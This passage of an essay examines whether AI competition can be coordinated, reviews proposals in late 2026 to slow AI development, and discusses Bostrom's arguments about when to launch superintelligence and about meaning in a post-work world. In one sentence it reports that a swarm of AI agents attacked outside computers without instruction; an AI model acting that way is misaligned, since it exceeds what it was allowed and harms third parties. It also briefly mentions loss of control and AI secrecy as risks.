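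The fishers could easily spot cheating because the boat would be in the wrong place. It took fish from the person whose turn it was, who therefore had a strong reason to object. The fishers also knew one another, and their number could not grow a thousandfold overnight. An agreement to limit digital minds would lack these advantages, because a firm could run extra copies inside an ordinary data centre and the harm would be spread over the whole world.

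The Montreal Protocol of 1987, an agreement to phase out CFCs, chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, shows that coordination can work on a global scale. Countries limited production, restricted trade with those that stayed out, and later paid poorer members to switch. Every country eventually joined. In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

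Restricting CFCs was easier for governments than restricting AI would be. Few companies made CFCs, and affordable substitutes became available that worked just as well in refrigerators. A country that gave up the most productive kind of mind would have no equally good substitute. A secret AI project would also be harder to detect than secret CFC production, because it releases no gas that foreign laboratories can measure, though the largest projects do need conspicuous amounts of electricity and chips.

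### Private information and broken promises

Even rational rivals can fail to make a deal that would benefit them both. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why states fight wars. Suppose two countries dispute 100 units of resources, and each would lose 10 units by fighting. If both agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning, the first expects a net 50 units from war and the second expects 30. Both would expect to do better with any division that gave the first country between 50 and 70 units than by fighting.

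Now suppose each has private information about its own strength. The first thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and the second thinks its own chance is 60%. The first will accept no less than 60 units and the second no less than 50, so no division of 100 will satisfy both. They could compare evidence, but a country that revealed where it hid its missiles might lose them. A *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical method for proving a statement without revealing anything else, might one day help. So might reliable lie detection, or negotiators whose minds others could inspect. But AI could also produce more convincing lies, and Assadi thinks nobody should be very confident about which effect will be stronger.

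A deal can also fail because a country can't commit to keeping it. Suppose the two countries agree on a 60–40 split, but the extra resources raise the first country's chance of winning a later war to 80%. The second would then expect only 10 units from a war, so the first could demand almost everything. The second does better by fighting immediately, when it can expect 30 units, even though both countries know exactly how strong the other is.

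To deter cheating, each country could deposit money that it would lose if it broke the agreement. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed this for climate treaties. If cheating would gain a country $50 billion and inspectors would catch it half the time, the deposit must be more than $100 billion. This could work for a limit on emissions, but hardly for a technology that might let a country that cheats dominate the world, because no deposit would be large enough.

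Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", machines that would enforce an agreement on everyone. Each side would need to be sure the other had not tampered with them. A programming contest in 2015 showed how hard that can be. Contestants wrote software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament inspection, and the software had to look honest but secretly cheat. The winning program counted an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could have received credit for dismantling weapons it kept.

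Some writers expect advanced AIs to solve these problems by showing one another their code. But today's AIs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and an inspector can learn little about what a system will do by reading them. Assadi says that future AIs of this kind might not be much easier to understand or modify at will than human brains. They might redesign themselves to be more transparent, which would help them cooperate, but only if transparency was worth more to them than secrecy.

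Wealth might make people less willing to fight, because a person with $10 million gains less from another million than a poor person does and has more to lose. But this depends on human psychology, and a mind with locust-like values would never have enough. Assadi also considers whether people's values might converge, either because many moral disputes are really about facts that research could settle or because careful reflection leads people to similar conclusions. Agreement on values would help most, since people who want the same thing have no reason to cheat one another.

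### Attempts to slow AI in late 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside computers without being instructed to. He proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to that of employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

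The evaluators address the problem of private information, because a company can trust a rival's promise more when an independent party can check it. Anthropic adopted this step on its own. In November it also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote there that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Four six-week delays would use up nearly all of a six-month lead.

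In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for laws on testing, outside evaluators and speed limits, but still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research before negotiating, to show China that the United States was serious. The group estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland's plan therefore fits the size of the problem better, but it requires the leader to take a risk before anyone else has promised anything.

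On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits of their own. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Within days Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The two companies want similar things, but like the fishers of Alanya, who numbered their spots, they would still have to agree on what to count.

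Governments have so far asked for less. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes its message to companies as to press ahead and "police yourselves".

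The Paris Call followed in November. According to its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and companies promised to have ways to shut their systems down. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak. It contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

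Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A response to Amodei, *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, also calls for a UN process. It recommends drawing on arms control to design inspections that work when countries distrust one another, and giving a body with wide legitimacy the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

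These efforts show that competitors can see the problem and that some will make small sacrifices to address it. The United States and China have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei. But no agreement yet binds a rival that would gain a lot by breaking it, so there is little evidence that strong coordination is achievable. The proposals also aim mainly to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control. A world that adopted all of them could still let minds copy themselves until their income fell to subsistence. The proposals would still help with Bostrom's problem by giving governments practice in inspecting AI projects and enforcing limits, which rules on copying would also require.

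### Choosing not to build replacements for people

A more direct way to avoid Bostrom's scenario would be to stop before machines can do every job. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes building "Tool AI" and refusing to build systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was highly capable but narrow. A small language model is general but neither very capable nor autonomous. Systems with two of the three properties would need careful management, and a limit on computing power would help keep companies from combining all three.

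Researchers could still use such tools to develop medicines and better machines. Many workers would lose their jobs, but fewer than under full automation. The proposal is meant to stop automation before the point where wages collapse in Korinek's models, though cures for some diseases would come later. If AGI had benefits that nothing else could provide, people could wait until they knew how to build it safely, and almost everyone would still be able to enjoy those benefits.

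The proposal acknowledges that progress on one of the three properties tends to bring progress on the others. By late 2026, agents that handle many kinds of task were already completing hours of research work without help, so a rule that allowed tools but not replacements would affect products that companies already sell. Countries would also have to coordinate. If machines that replace people produce more than people with tools, a country that builds them will outgrow one that doesn't. *Engineering the future* answers that a race to AGI would give power to the machines instead of to the winner. Governments that believe this have a selfish reason to stop, but those that think they can keep control would still be tempted to race.

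It also expresses the hope that AI could help people coordinate by finding agreements that would benefit everyone and by acting as a neutral mediator. People could start using AI this way before settling any larger question.

### When to build superintelligence

Waiting also has a drawback. *Engineering the future* says that almost everyone can wait for safe AGI and still benefit, but that many people alive today would die first. Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) starts from the fact that 170,000 people die every day. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation that might extend the life of a patient with a fatal illness.

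In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would stop ageing and keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If they must choose between building it now and never building it, building it increases their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

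People can also wait while research makes the technology safer. The table applies Bostrom's formula to a case in which each year of research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth.

| Chance that a launch today would kill everyone | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 20% | 8 months |
| 50% | 9.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years |

If any delay is worthwhile, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but people would also have about a 2% chance of dying from something else that year and missing a launch that would have saved them.

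In Bostrom's model, people who care less about the distant future, or value their hundredth extra year less than their first, should usually wait longer. Launching sooner makes more sense if life afterwards would be better, or if the model gives extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. Many versions of the model therefore favour what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

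The paper considers only people who are alive now, leaving out future generations and digital minds with moral status. The fate of such digital minds was the main subject of Bostrom's 2004 argument, so the paper has little bearing on the slow process he described then. Suppose a successful launch ended ageing, but competition wiped out humanity 200 years later. People alive at the launch could still expect about 186 years, so the acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to about 79%. Including everyone who might live after those 200 years could greatly change the result. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, when future people are counted, very long delays can be worthwhile if they make a permanent catastrophe less likely. He leaves that calculation for later work and says his models do not support any particular policy by themselves.

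He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early, push research into secret or military projects, or become permanent. Chips and methods could keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive when it resumed. A leading company could avoid many of these problems by giving up its own lead to take extra precautions, but its pause would end when a competitor caught up. A global ban could last longer, but strict enforcement could move the world towards totalitarian control, and weak enforcement would leave AI development to the least cooperative states.

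Bostrom suggests a smaller agreement in case the United States and China reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time. The two governments would agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors might confirm that their few biggest data centres were idle. A permanent limit on copying minds would be much harder to enforce, because it would have to cover every computer able to run one.

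## Whether a life in which nothing needs doing is a bad one

Suppose people avoid every danger described so far. Laws limit competition, everyone has a secure income from the machines, and conscious minds still exist to enjoy it. AI would still do everything better than people, including writing music and looking after children, so human effort might no longer have a point. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls this "the problem of utopia", the one people will face after solving all the others.

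Bostrom told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg (2024), in *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)*, that he was optimistic about life in a world where nothing needs doing, but that people might have to give up or rethink some of their values. In a 2025 interview quoted in Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan*, he said that "the goal is full unemployment", and that people would need a new basis for self-worth and new ways to fill their days.

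### When leisure also becomes unnecessary

In a *post-scarcity* world, everyone has plenty of material goods. Medieval peasants dreamed of one called Cockaigne, where the walls were made of sausages and cheese rained from the sky. Cuthbertson points out in *AI and the meaning of life* that people with full refrigerators already live in something like it.

Getting richer has not ended work so far. Almost a century ago, John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would by now work about 15 hours a week. According to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left*, the average week in rich countries has fallen from more than 60 hours in the late 19th century to fewer than 40. As people grew richer, they mostly chose to consume more rather than work even less. Some of that extra consumption was of *positional goods*, which people value because others have less. If two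 billionaires each want the world's longest yacht, no amount of growth can satisfy both. But wanting such goods gives people a reason to work only if somebody will pay them for it.

A *post-instrumental* world goes further, because no practical end requires human effort, whether at work or at home. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and this wider loss "deep redundancy". He compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together. Needs such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth give a day its shape, and he asks what would shape people's lives without them.

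Many leisure activities are partly practical. People shop to find things they will like, but an AI that knew their tastes could choose better. They exercise to stay fit, but tiny robots might condition their muscles while they slept. They study to gain knowledge, but a machine might one day write it directly into the brain.

That last technology would be extremely difficult to build. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom explained that a machine would have to read the connections between a person's brain cells, work out what they encode, and calculate how to add the new knowledge without damaging old memories or changing the person's character. Then it would have to alter perhaps trillions of connections. He considers this a task for a mature superintelligence, and until then people will have to learn by reading, thinking and talking.

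Even parents might not be needed. Bostrom writes that if an AI could be a better parent in every practical respect, people might slightly harm their children whenever they indulged in "DIY parenting". He allows some exceptions, such as a child's drawing, which parents treasure because their own child made it.

### What would be left of a Sunday dinner

Suppose a father cooks dinner for his daughter every Sunday, using his grandmother's recipe. He has several reasons, and machines would affect each differently.

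| His reason for cooking | What a machine could do instead | What remains of the reason |
|---|---|---|
| They need to eat | Serve a healthier meal immediately | Nothing |
| It is cheaper than a restaurant | Cook for almost nothing | Nothing |
| He wants to be a better cook | Write the skill into his brain | The process of learning, if he values it |
| He enjoys it | Produce the same enjoyment directly | The activity itself, if he wants more than the feeling |
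| His daughter likes him to cook for her | Make an identical dish | Nearly all of it |
| His grandmother hoped the family would keep making the dish | Make an identical dish | Nearly all of it |

The fourth row shows why deep redundancy is more unsettling than unemployment. A retired person can spend the day on hobbies for pleasure. If technology could supply the same pleasure without the hobby, even pleasure would no longer be a reason to pursue it.

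The last two reasons still apply because they involve a particular person. If a machine made the dish, the father would not have cooked for his daughter. Bostrom made a similar point to Bi about a robot that secretly replaced a parent. The child might never notice, but someone who values truth in relationships could still think something valuable had been lost.

These reasons can conflict with the others. If the machine's meal is healthier, the father's cooking is slightly worse for his daughter. He could let the machine choose the ingredients and still cook them himself, but a child might lose more if her parents did the rest of the child care too. Parents would have to decide how much worse their bedtime stories or advice could be than the machine's before their own presence no longer made up for the difference.

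### Five defences against futility

Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against a pointless life. The simplest is pleasure. He admits that it is intellectually uninteresting, but told Greenberg it might be "the most important single thing". Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes the pleasure he means as far richer than a drug high. Someone walking through the woods at sunrise, for example, might feel both the joy of a first child's birth and the excitement of a great discovery.

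Many people want more than pleasant feelings. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. He argued that most would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just seem to do them. Bostrom's other defences add some of what such people would miss if they had only pleasure.

Bostrom adds *experience texture*, which means that the pleasure comes with something worth attending to, such as a beautiful view or an important truth. Better minds might appreciate art or physics far more deeply than anyone can now. He also adds *autotelic* activities, which people value for their own sake, such as conversation and play. For people who also want a goal, he suggests *artificial purpose*. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts a rule against carrying it there, and people could likewise set themselves goals that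 forbid any help from AI.

The outermost defence is *sociocultural entanglement*, the purposes that come from ties to other people and to traditions. Examples are the father's dinner, a promise to a dying relative, and a religious fast, which a robot cannot keep on a person's behalf.

A long life made of these things might still become dull. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, an immortal called Peer keeps giving himself new passions, moving from mathematics and opera to making table legs. Bostrom replies that some pleasures do not wear out. A person may run out of new insights into Shakespeare, but a cup of tea on a 200th birthday may be as good as one a century earlier. He also suggested to Bi that people might ration their discoveries, saving some unsolved mysteries for special occasions as they would bottles of a rare champagne.

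According to *New Book Summary*, he also replies that people should want good lives rather than dramatic stories. A war makes a better film than a quiet year with friends, but few people would choose to live through a war.

In a review of Bostrom's book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton points out that Bostrom does not explain how to weigh the pleasure and beauty of life in utopia, however great, against a loss of meaning. Without such an account, nobody can say that the gains would make up for the loss. This matters less when comparing utopia with the present world, since Bostrom thinks that ending today's suffering might be reason enough to want utopia.

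### Whether achievement needs real stakes

A doctor who cures a patient has done something more important than a golfer who wins a match, even if both worked equally hard. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that machines threaten achievements like the doctor's. People may still take part in valuable work, but if a machine does the difficult part, they deserve little credit for the result.

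The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning in life raises the same problem. He holds that a meaningful life is directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. People whose efforts were redundant could not meet that condition. Bostrom accepts this, but asks why it would not be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good. Utopia would offer more good things to appreciate and more time for them. He also proposes his own theory, on which a life can have meaning without producing anything good.

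Hammerton thinks Bostrom shows that at least one plausible theory allows for meaning in utopia, but that he does not defend that theory against its rivals. The dispute is partly about what people want when they want meaning. Someone who spends a lifetime listening closely to music may live very well without achieving what a composer does, and if achievement is what matters, appreciation is not a substitute for it.

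Some achievements could still be valuable because they are difficult. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that a difficult feat can be valuable even if its product is worthless. On that view, climbing Everest would still be a valuable achievement even if anyone could teleport to the top. People continued to climb Everest after a helicopter pilot landed on the summit in 2005.

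Chess also suggests that people can enjoy a contest that machines have mastered. The Economist notes that interest in the game has grown since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Players mostly want to know which of two people will win, which they can't learn from a stronger computer.

Competitive sport might lose its point if a computer could predict how the players would perform. In his review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines a future in which scientists know everyone's genetic potential for weightlifting and the best training plan for each person. A program could then predict years ahead who would lift the most, and the contest would only show who had missed a training session. If people also had robot bodies, the winner might be whoever could afford the best one.

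Team sports would remain less predictable, because a gust of wind can decide a match. Players could also agree to ignore the forecasts and compete in standard bodies, as chess players already agree not to consult a computer. Sport would then depend on rules against cheating even more than it does now, but it would not necessarily end.

For people who need danger, Alexander prefers Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where utopia does not apply. A climber who fell into a crevasse there could die, because no machine would come to help. Alexander asks what should happen if the climber begs for rescue. A safe word would save people who changed their minds, but it would also remove the danger they came for. He adds that arguments over such rules could make politics a lasting source of purpose.

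### Whether chosen purposes are hollow

Some people want to make a difference to others, so a game they invented for themselves would not satisfy them. Bostrom suggests that one person could deliberately create a need that only another could meet. In Alexander's example, a person promises to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest. The promise gives the friend a reason to climb, and the first person has done some good by providing that reason.

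Alexander calls this "a little gimmicky", since the need exists only because somebody arranged it, and the sad person could end it at any moment. He finds it more natural to compete for a community that cares about the result, as footballers do in the World Cup. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* gives a gentler description of Bostrom's "gift of purpose", in which a friend needs a particular person to do something for them.

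A purpose can begin arbitrarily and still become serious. Nobody needed football before people invented it, but a player who misses a penalty in a final really does disappoint millions of supporters. Traditions have an advantage over newly invented purposes because no living person arranged them for the participants' benefit. Bostrom's examples include honouring ancestors and keeping religious rituals. Alexander doubts that religion would still provide purpose, since a superintelligence might discover whether any god exists, and worship without mystery might feel like a routine obligation.

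None of this would satisfy somebody who wants to meet an urgent need that nobody created on purpose. That wish conflicts with the wish for a world without such needs, because people can be rescued only if they are in danger. Firefighters who love their work but would be glad to see fires end already think that other people's safety matters more than their own sense of purpose.

The objection is stronger for people who lose a purpose without choosing to. A friend told Greenberg that she would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but that she now preferred an AI to some of her other friends. Bostrom agreed that this could remove one way people are useful to one another. The father has a reason to cook dinner only while his daughter wants him to, so the ties that form Bostrom's last defence are not completely safe.

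### Whether dependence on AI is degrading

People who relied on AI for everything might come to resemble pets. Danaher has argued that growing reliance on robots could turn people from *moral agents*, who act and take responsibility, into *moral patients*, who mainly benefit from what others do. A reader of Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* was harsher, writing that creatures that contribute nothing to their ecosystem are parasites.

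Bostrom answers part of this charge by saying that utopians could be active and, with enhanced minds, might take on harder challenges than anyone does now. He does not seem to find dependence shameful in itself. In *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Raskin asked whether his childhood of inventing games with friends had been the right idea. Bostrom said yes and added, "I think we might all be like children again," though people would have to do the playing themselves.

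Children depend completely on others, and few people think this makes childhood degrading. But good parents want their children to grow up, and children cannot replace bad parents. Adults who depended on AI would be safer if they kept the power to replace it. The political risk of dependence therefore seems worse than any insult to human dignity. A person might also dislike dependence on principle, and Bostrom gives no argument that this would be a mistake.

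In his review for Overcoming Bias, Hanson finds it unlikely that beings like present-day humans would stay rich, peaceful and in control of far more capable machines for long. He also thinks Bostrom describes what would please academics in rich Western countries, and offers little to people in other times and places, who have wanted honour, victory over enemies or countless descendants.

Arena Magazine adds that people with the power to redesign themselves would not stay human, and asks why the book says so little about other kinds of mind. That power would make forecasts of life in utopia less reliable. It would also make lasting boredom less likely, because bored people could change what they enjoy.

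### What happens when people stop working

WIRED interviewed Bostrom in May 2026 about humanity's "big retirement". Retired people are an obvious group to study, but many were already ill when they retired, so simply comparing them with workers would mislead. Economists therefore look at what happens when people become old enough to draw a pension.

Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov (2018) used this method on American data and found that retirement raised life satisfaction immediately and improved health over the following years. However, Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore (2018) found that deaths among American men rise by about 2% just after age 62, when they can first claim Social Security and many stop working. Both findings could be true, since retirement could benefit most people and still harm a few.

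Unemployed people do much worse. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village that had lost its textile factory. The villagers had far more time to read, but their borrowing from the library fell by about half, even though the library had stopped charging a fee. Jahoda later argued that, besides money, a job gives people a structured day, contact with others, status and a shared purpose. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009) combined the results of more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people and 16% of employed people. The studies that followed people over time indicated that losing work was one cause of these problems.

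Unemployed people have usually lost income as well as work, and they live among people who still have jobs. Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployed people in Britain felt less unhappy if unemployment was high in their region, or if their partner was also out of work. In Germany, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed people who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. Their days hardly changed, but their life satisfaction rose. People who retired from a job showed no similar gain.

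The German result suggests that much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to do what society expects. If nobody had a job, nobody would lose status by not having one. But the retired Germans also no longer had to look for work or deal with the employment office, and they could think of themselves as having earned their rest, which somebody who had never been needed could not do.

An experiment in a refugee camp in Bangladesh separated work from income more directly. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to receive paid work, the same amount of money without work, or neither. Paid work improved their psychological well-being, while money alone did not. When the researchers later offered the workers more work without pay, 66% were willing to do it.

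This is the best evidence against easy optimism about leisure. But the refugees had few other ways to spend their time, and their camp was nothing like a rich society with schools, clubs and freedom to travel. The result also gives some support to Bostrom's idea of artificial purposes, because the jobs existed only because researchers had created them. The workers could still believe their work was useful, which would be harder if they knew a machine could do it better.

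People may need only a little work to get its mental health benefits. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) used surveys of about 71,000 people in Britain and found that moving into a job of up to eight hours a week reduced the risk of mental health problems by about 30%. Longer hours brought no further benefit. If that result held more widely, a society could share out the few jobs for which people still wanted humans. But one day of work a week may help partly because it makes a person count as employed, and the value of that status again depends on what others do.

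Lottery winners have money without the shame of unemployment. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. People who won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect had not faded after a decade. The effect on day-to-day happiness was smaller and less certain. These results are weak evidence about life without work, because most winners keep working. In related research on Swedish players, a prize worth $100,000 reduced a winner's yearly earnings by only about $1,100.

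Two basic-income trials have a similar limitation, because recipients knew the payments would end and so had good reason to stay employable. From 2017 to 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month whether or not they found a job. Recipients worked slightly more than the control group and rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8. But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered the survey, so happier recipients may have been more likely to reply. In Vivalt's three-year American trial, recipients felt less stress in the first year, but the improvement had disappeared by the second.

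Trials that pay scattered individuals also cannot show how customs change when a whole community has less need to work. Bostrom thinks those customs would matter a lot. He wants a "leisure culture" that teaches people to enjoy art, nature, games and conversation, and told Cuthbertson that schools would have to teach appreciation instead of usefulness. Aristocrats and monks have lived in such cultures, but they were small groups who relied on other people to grow much of their food.

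The Canadian town of Dauphin came a little closer to a life in which nothing needs doing in the 1970s, when an experiment guaranteed every family there a minimum income. Evelyn Forget (2011) found that hospital stays fell by 8.5% relative to those of similar people elsewhere, partly because fewer people needed treatment for injuries and mental health problems. But most families earned too much to receive a payment, and most adults kept working.
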